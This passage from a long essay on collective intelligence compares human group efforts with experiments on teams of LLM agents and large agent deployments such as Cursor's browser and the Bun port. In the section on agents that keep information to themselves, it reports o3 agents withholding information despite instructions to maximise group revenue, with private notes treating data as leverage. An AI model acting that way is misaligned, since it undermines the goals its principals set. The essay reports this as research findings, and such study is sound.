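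The World would probably have played about as well with only Krush and some twenty analysts. It might have played better at the end, because on move 52 the voters narrowly rejected the move that Krush and the bulletin board preferred. But nobody could have named those twenty people in June, so the crowd was useful mainly as a way of finding them.

The slow pace also helped the World. Kasparov's great advantage in ordinary chess was how far he could calculate in his head, but here everyone could move pieces around on a board, look up old games and run a chess program. The commenter who compared the ratings found it hard to beat people 1,000 points below him in games at a move a day. But Kasparov had human advisers and the program Deep Junior, and he could read the World's plans on its public bulletin board.

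How a crowd works together seems to matter as much as its size. According to Nielsen, an earlier World Team with a different system lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of nearly 70,000 people in 2024, and Magnus Carlsen drew with one of about 143,000 in 2025. The draw is hard to interpret because any voter with a phone could have consulted a chess program much stronger than Carlsen, even if the rules prohibited it.

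### The Polymath project

Mathematics tests a way of combining people's work that doesn't rely on voting, since nobody votes on whether a proof is correct. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. He proposed to find out by looking for a new proof of part of the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

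The theorem is about something like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. For any line length and any fraction of the squares, however small, if the board has enough dimensions, every set containing that fraction of its squares includes a complete line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for lines of three squares.

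Anyone could join by commenting on the blog. Gowers asked people to post small, half-formed ideas immediately instead of working on them alone, so that others could build on them. After 37 days he announced that they had probably solved the problem, and the method extended to lines of any length, which was more than he had asked for. Gowers and Nielsen wrote in *Nature* later that year that 27 people had contributed about 800 mathematical comments, totaling 170,000 words.

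A few people did much of the work, so the average of 30 comments per person is misleading. Gowers had expected dozens of regular contributors, but he wrote afterwards that the number settled down to a handful, all of whom he already knew. One was Terence Tao, another Fields medallist. The whole group included a schoolteacher but was mostly professional mathematicians. It was about a two-thousandth the size of the crowd that played Kasparov.

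Polymath is therefore good evidence that several talented people can work together quickly on one hard problem, but poor evidence that a large number of less talented people could have solved it. Nobody knows how long Gowers or Tao would have taken alone, so the time saved by collaborating is also unclear.

A later Polymath project gives a better idea of which part of the work a group can do. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved such a limit before. Tao organized a Polymath project to improve Zhang's method, and within months it had cut the limit to 4,680. James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, then lowered it to 600 with a different method, and Tao independently found much the same one. The Polymath group used the new method to reach 246.

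The group cut Zhang's number by a factor of almost 15,000, which he would have struggled to do alone in the same time. But each round of improvements depended on an idea that one person had. Improving a bound also suits a group unusually well, because people can work on separate parts of the argument and everyone can see whether the number has gone down.

### Relays of programmers

Most of Polymath's contributors could follow the whole argument. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested whether people could solve a hard problem when each had much less time than a person would need to think it through. In its relay programming experiments, each programmer worked on a puzzle for a few minutes, wrote notes and handed the puzzle to someone who had never seen it before.

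Handing over work in a relay takes time. If each shift lasts ten minutes and a newcomer spends six of them reading the notes, only four are left for progress. A puzzle that takes one person an hour then takes fifteen people, working one after another, two and a half hours. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, progress stops however many people join, even on a puzzle that any member could have solved alone in an afternoon.

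This is an extreme form of Brooks's ramp-up problem, because every worker is a newcomer. Good notes can reduce it, as Krush's tree of moves did for the World Team. But notes help only if people can write down what they have understood, and a half-formed idea about why an approach might work is often the hardest thing to write down. Ought later moved on to experiments in which people judged parts of an argument without seeing all of it.

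### Small and large research teams

Chess games and blog projects are single cases, but Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) looked for a general pattern in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They reported in *Nature* that small teams tended to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

They measured disruption by looking at what later papers cite. If a paper replaces the work it was based on, later authors will cite it and ignore its references. If it builds on that work, they will cite both. Let a be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Then

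D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

D runs from −1 for work that purely develops what came before to 1 for work that completely displaces it. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 20 cite only its references, then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4.

Two famous physics papers show what D is meant to capture. A 1987 paper that proposed self-organized criticality, a new theory of how systems such as sand piles produce avalanches of every size, has a D of 0.86. A 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier, has a D of −0.58, because people who cite it usually cite the earlier theory as well. Both were major achievements, so a low D does not mean the work was bad.

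As teams grew from one person to 50, the typical paper fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, while patents fell by 30 and software by 50. Wu and colleagues found that most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it was not mainly due to original people preferring small teams.

Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later cast doubt on the measure by pointing out that reference lists have been getting longer, which lowers D even if the research is just as original. Suppose the paper in the example above had cited more of the older literature, so that 20 of the 60 also cited one of its references and 40 more papers cited only its references. D would then be (40 − 40) / 140 = 0, although the paper's findings would be the same.

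Team sizes grew over the same decades as reference lists, so the two effects are easy to confuse. When Petersen and colleagues allowed for this, they found only a very small negative relationship between team size and disruption, which turned positive for teams of eight or more. Missing data can also distort the results. If a database omits a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as it is cited.

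We therefore can't safely conclude that large teams make scientists less original, but there is also little sign here that they make them much more original. The clearest benefit of large teams is that they can do research too big for anyone else. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the paper reporting their detection a century later had about a thousand authors.

### Are corporations superintelligent?

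Some people think that arguments about future superintelligence overlook the superintelligences that already exist. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, argues that groups of people are superintelligences because they can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and complains that hardly anyone tries to design these groups well. Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents.

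The economist Glen Weyl similarly thinks, according to the Harvard Gazette, that a system's ability to monitor itself and respond to new information is a better sign of intelligence than whether it does a task the way a person would. His example was Kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement. Managers can't teach every worker everything about making a car, so they have to bet on which information will help workers improve their own part of the process. NUMMI supports his view, since teams there designed their own jobs and the plant did much better than the one it replaced.

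Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of AI, took the other side in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He agrees that corporations are superhuman at tasks they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he thinks other tasks don't divide this way. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player but probably would not have played much better than that person. He cites Kasparov's victory over the World as a similar case.

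Yudkowsky also argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies are often strategically dumber than their smartest employee, and a person can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals. No human can find better moves than a modern chess program in this way. If the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, even a grandmaster should assume that the move is good. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey of group intelligence adds that share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had already seen that keeping the executive was a mistake. This is a fair point, but outsiders also demand many changes that would be mistakes, and people tend to forget those.

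Much of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. If it means any group that can do what its members can't do alone, then corporations qualify, but so does a good pub quiz team. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety organization, thought a superintelligence should be at least as good as humans at nearly everything, from proving theorems to composing music. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* replies that we should judge an organization only by the skills its goals require. But by that standard a thermostat is very intelligent, because it only has to keep a room warm.

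The evidence fits Yudkowsky's distinction fairly well. The Manhattan Project and NUMMI achieved a great deal by dividing work that could be split among many people. But General Motors was slow to use what its own managers had learned at NUMMI, and in 1959 China's leaders kept trying to collect grain that many of their officials knew did not exist.

Kasparov versus the World supports him less than he suggests. The World lost, but it combined ideas from at least four people into moves that Krush would not have found by herself, and it nearly drew with the best player alive. One comment on the AISafety.info article about corporations goes further and suggests that if people organized themselves cleverly enough, their interactions could imitate the mind of a single greater intelligence. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the relays suggest one serious obstacle, which is that people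 have to put their thoughts into words and wait for someone else to read them, while a single mind can immediately use everything it has just thought of.

### Recognizing a good idea

A group can't benefit from a brilliant suggestion unless the people in charge recognize its value. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each member independently suggests one idea, and a judge picks the one that seems best. A perfect judge always finds the best idea. For an imperfect judge, suppose that the correlation between an idea's apparent and actual quality is 0.5.

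| People suggesting ideas | Average quality with a perfect judge | Average quality with an imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 149 |

The gains from adding people shrink quickly. With a perfect judge, going from 10 people to 1,000 adds 34 points, about the same as going from 1,000 to a million. The quality of the judge matters more than the number of people, since 1,000 people with an imperfect judge do only about as well as ten with a perfect one. A real group would probably do worse still, because people with the same training tend to have the same ideas. The invented figures also leave out people building on each other's suggestions, as Krush and the Polymath contributors did.

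In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be very strong. It was the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. If someone in a company of Go players had suggested that move, their colleagues would probably have talked them out of it.

Good ideas are much easier to recognize in some kinds of work than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step even if none of them could have found it, so a good idea from an unknown contributor has a reasonable chance of being accepted. A chess team can test a move by looking for a refutation, though it may miss one, as the World did on move 54. A company's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, and even then people argue about why. Large numbers of people should therefore make up for some missing talent in mathematics,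 but for much less in strategy.

Writers have also disagreed about whether the likeness between corporations and AI makes AI less worrying. In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote that the fear of a superintelligence that ruthlessly pursues one goal really describes capitalism. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that the resemblance is real but proves nothing about AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, which is no reason to think nobody will build one.

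## Controlled experiments on teams of AI agents

AI researchers can test what additional workers contribute more directly than historians can, because they can give the same task to one instance of a model and to several identical instances. Historians cannot rerun the Manhattan Project with half as many workers. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, mostly with teams of two to thirty agents.

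The agents in these experiments run on large language models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A short word is usually one token. Tokens are the closest thing an AI team has to working hours, since developers pay for each one and a model allowed more of them can work longer on a problem.

### One budget divided among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model worked in five arrangements:

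- a single agent worked alone
- in an independent team, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them
- in a decentralized team, agents discussed the task with each other over several rounds
- in a centralized team, a coordinator divided the task, then checked and combined the results
- a hybrid team had a coordinator, but its members could also talk to each other.

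The researchers tested 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements. The full set would have been 270, but Anthropic withdrew one of its models before they could run it on two of the benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in three of the arrangements, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
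| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Centralized teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent on financial analysis (63.1 against 34.9). On planning, independent teams scored 70 per cent lower than the single agent (17.0 against 56.8). Across all the benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent.

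The financial questions split easily into parts. For example, one agent studied the news about a merger, another read the company's filings, and a third looked at the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material.

In Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from raw materials, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. Only the crafting was necessary, and the team spent part of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

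### What equal budgets mean

Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agents the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. This is like a company with money for one day's work, which can hire either one person for the day or three people for a third of a day each. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed budget helps, not whether adding workers does.

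A developer with a large datacenter would more likely give every agent a full budget. A team could then hardly do as badly as the Minecraft teams did, because one member could ignore the others and finish the task alone. The gains might also be larger, since the financial teams won with only a fraction of a normal budget per agent. The Minecraft losses also don't confirm Brooks's law, which is about adding people to a late project.

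Splitting the token budget across a team leaves each agent few tokens for reasoning. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3. At 4,800 tokens per attempt, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team had about 110.

The budgets may not have been equal in practice. The hybrid teams completed nearly as many tasks as the single agents, 45.2 per cent against 46.6, but only a fifth as many per thousand tokens, so they must have used almost five times as many tokens. One explanation is that the matched budget covered the agents' reasoning but not all of the messages between them. If so, the teams had more resources than the single agents and still did no better on average.

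### Errors and checking

Kim and colleagues reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams amplified them 4.4 times. They estimated these figures from records of the agents' work, as a measure of how much extra computation went to coordination failures, so the figures do not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes.

The effect on final results was much smaller. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks, centralized teams failed 53.7 per cent, and independent teams failed 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. The size of the amplification also did not significantly predict a team's score once the researchers controlled for other features of the team.

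The ranking still makes sense, because a coordinator who reads each agent's work can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas the independent teams just joined their members' outputs together. Centralized teams also forgot established facts less often, in 8.3 per cent of their work compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for the baseline.

On the web research benchmark, the researchers also mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, centralized teams did better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than with weak workers under a strong one. In Harlan Mills's surgical team, the most able person is in charge but also writes all the code. The coordinator in these AI teams mostly assigned work and combined the results, so its ability mattered less.

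### How far the results generalize

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict a team's score from the ability of the AI model, the number of agents and tools, and measures of how the team coordinated. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores on combinations not used to fit it. A simpler model that used only ability, tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination added almost no predictive power.

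The full model was better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best one for 87 per cent of unseen combinations, although these came from the same six benchmarks. It was less accurate at predicting scores on a new benchmark.

The most reliable pattern was that teams helped least where a single agent already did well. When a single agent scored above about 45 per cent, adding more agents tended to worsen the results. The researchers checked this rule on software repair and command-line tasks, with eight models for each, and it held in 15 of 16 cases.

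Some of this pattern would appear even if teamwork had no effect, because each score in that check came from only 20 tasks. Suppose an agent that would complete 45 per cent of such tasks in the long run gets lucky and completes 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent. A team given the same tasks would then probably score lower, and so would the same agent on a second attempt. The losses in Minecraft were far too large to be explained by luck, but luck makes the exact position of the threshold doubtful. When Kim and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they called the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

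### Effective team size

Teams can also pool their judgement by averaging or voting, but extra members add little if their errors are correlated, as the errors in the Chinese county officials' harvest reports were.

A short calculation shows how quickly this limits a team. Suppose that N members each estimate a quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, v (the average squared error), and the errors of any two members have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of the estimates is N × v from the members' own errors plus N × (N − 1) × r × v from the pairs. To get the average, we divide the sum by N, which divides the variance by N²:

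variance of the average = v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N.

The average of n fully independent estimates has a variance of v / n. The two are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

This n is the effective team size, the number of independent members who would give as much evidence as the actual team. If r is 0, n equals N. If r is above 0, n cannot exceed 1 / r, however many members join.

| Members | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
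|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the thousand members were independent, their majority vote would almost never be wrong. With the correlation, the majority would be right only about 73 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a majority of nine independent members.

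The formula applies only to pooled judgement. If a thousand copies of a model each translate a different page, they produce a thousand translated pages, though they may all mistranslate the same word. Correlated error therefore limits how reliable a large group of copies can become much more than it limits how much work the group can do.

### Thirty copies that count as one

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used this formula from survey statistics to measure teams of language models. The title refers to the human rope-pulling experiments. Most of their work used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

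Up to thirty copies of the model answered 724 hard multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and logic, 198 graduate-level science questions, and 1,017 arithmetic word problems. Each copy first answered alone. In the debate condition, there were two further rounds in which each copy saw the other copies' answers and revised its own.

Thirty debating copies gave the equivalent of about 1.2 independent answers on the multiple-choice questions, a similar number on the science questions, and about 1.8 on the arithmetic problems. These numbers measure how varied the answers were, so thirty copies that all gave the right answer would also count as one independent answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies already agreed almost completely before they debated.

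Debate had a larger effect on the arithmetic problems, where it made the copies more alike. The measure of agreement, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.78. In one comparison condition, each copy saw only its own earlier answer and could revise it. In a second, each copy saw answers to unrelated questions. Thirty copies in either condition gave about as much variety as six independent answers, more than three times as much as thirty copies that had debated.

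Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from about 10 per cent to between 26 and 28 per cent, whether the copies debated or just reconsidered their own answers. The improvement therefore seems to have come from reconsidering, with little contribution from the other copies' arguments. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective member.

Bertalanič and Fortuna explained the growing agreement with a simple model. Suppose that each time an agent hears from another, a tenth of the remaining disagreement disappears. If every agent hears from four others in each of three rounds, 0.9^12 ≈ 28 per cent of the original disagreement remains. Hearing from two others in each of six rounds leaves the same amount, because both plans involve twelve exchanges. In their tests, plans with the same number of exchanges usually ended at similar levels of agreement, with the largest differences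 when there was only one round. Talking to more colleagues or holding more meetings should thus have much the same effect on how independent the members remain.

Building teams from three model families trained by different companies (Qwen, Llama and Ministral) raised the highest effective size a team could reach.

| Questions | One model family | Three model families |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.9 |
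| Graduate science | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Even the mixed teams never counted as more than three independent members. A team drawn from three families would count as exactly three if all copies within a family were identical and the families were independent of each other.

Making a team more independent may not improve its answers if that means replacing a strong model with a weaker one. In web research tests by Kim and colleagues, centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed the task directly scored 2 points higher. A developer would want several models of similar strength that fail in different ways.

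The effective sizes would also be easier to interpret alongside results from a human team that had answered the same questions. Thirty students who sit the same exam will all tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so some of their errors are correlated too. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often the copies were right and wrong on the same questions, and again found a limit that adding copies could not raise. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say how much of that limit comes from using copies and how much from the questions.

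### Teams that grow too large

Adding agents can eventually make a team's answers worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which one to eight agents took turns speaking, each reading everything said before. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the final answer.

Small models with seven or eight billion parameters did worse in teams than alone. With larger models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall as teams grew. The decline was sharpest for logical reasoning, while accuracy on factual questions held up better in larger teams.

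The evidence for exactly how accuracy changes with team size is thin. Each team answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each, for a total of 51 answers. In one test on abstract algebra, Qwen got 31 of the 51 right (60.8 per cent) with two agents, 37 (72.5 per cent) with four and 33 (64.7 per cent) with eight. The difference of four answers between four agents and eight could easily be chance. Llama's fall on reasoning questions was larger, about 14 answers out of 51 between one agent and eight.

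A larger team also produces a longer conversation, and language models can lose track of long texts. To separate this effect from that of team size, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with meaningless filler. The upside-down U remained, which suggests that length alone was not the cause. But the filler may have been easier to ignore than mistaken arguments from seven other agents.

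Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Teams using the weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams whose agents discussed the task directly with each other peaked at a smaller size, and centralized teams gained little beyond five. They estimated that doubling a team roughly triples the number of turns. If this continued to ten agents, the team would take 157 turns, and a budget of 4,800 tokens would leave about 30 for each turn, barely enough for a sentence or two.

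Limiting which agents communicate with each other may allow larger teams. Li and colleagues cite work by Chen Qian and others in which each agent passed information only to its neighbours in a network. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as the team grew to hundreds of agents and beyond. It eventually levelled off, but at a far larger team size than in the experiments where every agent read everything. Large human organizations also limit who talks to whom so that they can function at their size.

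### An optimum of eight agents

Software projects are a more natural test of a large team than exam questions are. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents write web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. They found that about eight agents worked best.

This optimum is the team size at which the average agent used the fewest tokens. The researchers did not measure quality as they varied the number of agents, so we don't know which team size produced the best software. Total token use kept rising as the team grew. As a hypothetical example, if one agent uses 10,000 tokens on a job and eight agents use 40,000 between them, the average falls to 5,000 per agent but the total quadruples.

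Wu and colleagues also proposed a team structure inspired by the surgical team that Brooks described. A coordinator divides the work among specialist agents and combines the results, and the specialists rarely talk to each other. On five web applications, this team completed 84 per cent of the required features on average, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, a system that gives agents roles in an imaginary software company. But the new team used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the extra tokens and time may explain much of the difference.

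The team's results were closer to those of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The team completed 85.7 per cent of the features and Claude Code completed 82.0 per cent. They used nearly the same number of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. With only five applications tested, a difference of less than four points is weak evidence that the team is better. The team's specialists write the code themselves, unlike the supporting staff in Mills's team.

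### Agents that keep information to themselves

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested the common assumption that copies of one model would cooperate perfectly because they have the same goals. In its game, ten agents, all running on the same model, each held some of 100 pieces of information. To complete a task, an agent needed four particular pieces, most of which other agents held. It could look up who had them and ask. Agents lost nothing by helping, because they could send a copy and keep the original.

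Every agent had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed, so it neither gained nor lost by helping others. With perfect play, the ten agents could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, or 79 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, or 17 per cent, although it was more capable than o3-mini, which completed 103. Across eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance in the game.

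To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When the game automatically answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it understood how to play. When the game made every request and o3 had only to answer, o3 reached 15 per cent, because the agents were failing to send information that others had asked for.

Their written reasoning suggests that some of this was deliberate. About 39 per cent of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game involved no bargaining. Such notes may not reflect what caused a model's choices. The smaller o3-mini completed half the possible tasks by itself but only 17 per cent when the game automatically made requests on its behalf, perhaps because the flood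 of requests confused it.

When each agent earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for every piece it shared, o3's output almost tripled. Telling agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished tasks at once doubled the output of another model, GPT-5-mini. Even copies with identical instructions can thus have something like a principal-agent problem, and the remedies resemble those that human organizations use.

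The researchers then doubled the team to twenty agents. The table gives the number of tasks completed and the change in output per agent.

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents | Output per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | −13% |
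| o3 | 34 | 73 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | +14% |
| Perfect play | 204 | 400 | −2% |

Output per agent fell by about 11 per cent for the typical model. This is slightly less than the 13 to 21 per cent that open-source programmers lose when a team doubles in size, although the two kinds of work have little in common. Several totals varied widely from run to run.

Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper fall in efficiency, defined as the share of ready tasks that agents actually submitted. It dropped from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent for o3-mini. But for all eight models, the figure for twenty agents exactly equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the maximum for a team of that size. The comparison therefore seems to mix two measures. Dividing the totals for ten agents by 200 in the same way gives 80.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5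 Pro and 51.4 per cent for o3-mini, so the real fall was modest.

### Do stronger models work better together?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Kim and colleagues say that much the same arrangements still worked best with newer models that they had not used to build their predictions. These results suggest that the penalties have not disappeared, but they are not enough to show whether the penalties are shrinking.

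As models get stronger, some penalties may well shrink while others grow. Copies of stronger models seem to be more alike. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced their seven-billion-parameter model with one of 32 billion, the highest effective team size fell from 1.8 to 1.3 on the arithmetic problems and from 1.2 to just over 1 on the other two sets. They also tested a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It was right 87 per cent of the time by itself, and five copies of it had an effective team size of 1.02. Part of this similarity is harmless, because models that are usually right will usually agree.

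Coordination might instead improve as models become more capable. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, small models gained nothing from teamwork, while larger ones could gain from working with a few others. A model that follows instructions more reliably should also waste fewer messages. But o3 performed poorly in the sharing game, so a more capable model can be worse at working with others.

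The 45 per cent threshold is the hardest result to apply to future models. If a new model completes 80 per cent of a benchmark alone, the rule predicts that a team will not help it there. The same model may still complete only 20 per cent of a harder set of tasks, where a team could be useful. To learn whether large numbers of strong agents can do what one cannot, researchers would need to test them on tasks that a single agent usually fails and give every member of the team a full budget.

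## Hundreds of AI agents on one job

Three cases from 2026 come closer to such a test. Each involved dozens or hundreds of agents and far larger budgets than the controlled experiments. But nobody had one agent attempt the same job alone, so the effect of using many agents is partly guesswork.

### Cursor's web browser

The company Cursor makes a programming tool in which AI agents write code. In January 2026 it described trying to have agents carry out projects that usually take a human team months. Single agents were too slow for this, according to Lin in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, so the company ran many at once on the same program.

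At first, the agents had equal rank and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait until it released the lock. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

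Only one agent can hold a lock at a time, so a lock limits how fast a team can work. If each task takes an agent an hour, including 24 minutes holding the lock, the team can finish at most 60 / 24 = 2.5 tasks an hour, whether it has three agents or three hundred.

Cursor then removed the locks. Agents could read the file at any time, but an agent's edit failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents now made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. None took charge of a hard problem, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

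The third design was a hierarchy. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task and handed in the code without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor also tried an "integrator" to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but dropped it because it held up more work than it saved. Extra layers of management can slow work in firms too.

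With this hierarchy, hundreds of agents worked for nearly a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Most of the experimental teams had stopped improving before they reached ten members. Cursor's workers probably avoided that limit because they did not talk to each other, so each new worker added hardly any communication.

### What outsiders found

The million lines are Cursor's own figure, and a count of lines shows little about whether a program works. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said only that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026) in the Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. One of the company's engineers told her that he would not delete Chrome and use Cursor's browser instead.

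The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined the code in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. When Cursor announced the browser, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions, which made many people sceptical. Cursor fixed both problems within days, and Willison then got the browser running. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible but had misplaced quotation marks. He took the obvious faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. He was very impressed, though he did not expect projects like this to compete with the major browsers soon.

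The agents also had help that a team inventing a new product would lack. Willison noticed that the project included copies of the official web standards, which describe in detail what a browser should do.

If "hundreds" means 300 agents, one agent working at the same pace would have needed about 300 weeks, or almost six years. Cursor's design doesn't seem to require several agents at once, since one agent could plan, then work, then judge. So the browser is better evidence that using many agents saves time than that it makes new things possible.

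However, more time helps an AI agent somewhat differently than it helps a person. Someone who spends six years on a program comes to know it well, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Lin found that agents drifted off course on long runs and needed periodic fresh starts. An agent that starts afresh a thousand times is much like a thousand agents working one after another, as the programmers did in Ought's relays. Whether one agent could have built the browser depends on how much information about the job the code and notes can preserve between starts.

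### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, which Zig leaves largely to the programmer. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run.

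In May 2026 Sumner used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The job took about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. Up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, worked at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in making Claude look good.

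He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents usually worked in groups of four: one wrote the code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and one made the corrections. Half of the 64 agents were thus checking other agents' work. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so that reasoning could not persuade them to accept a mistake.

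The table shows how the workflows divided the job.

| Stage | How the work was split | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the code | by file | reviewers compare it with the Zig original |
| Make it compile | by package of Rust code, about 100 in all | the compiler reports no errors |
| Make the commands run | by command | the command no longer crashes |
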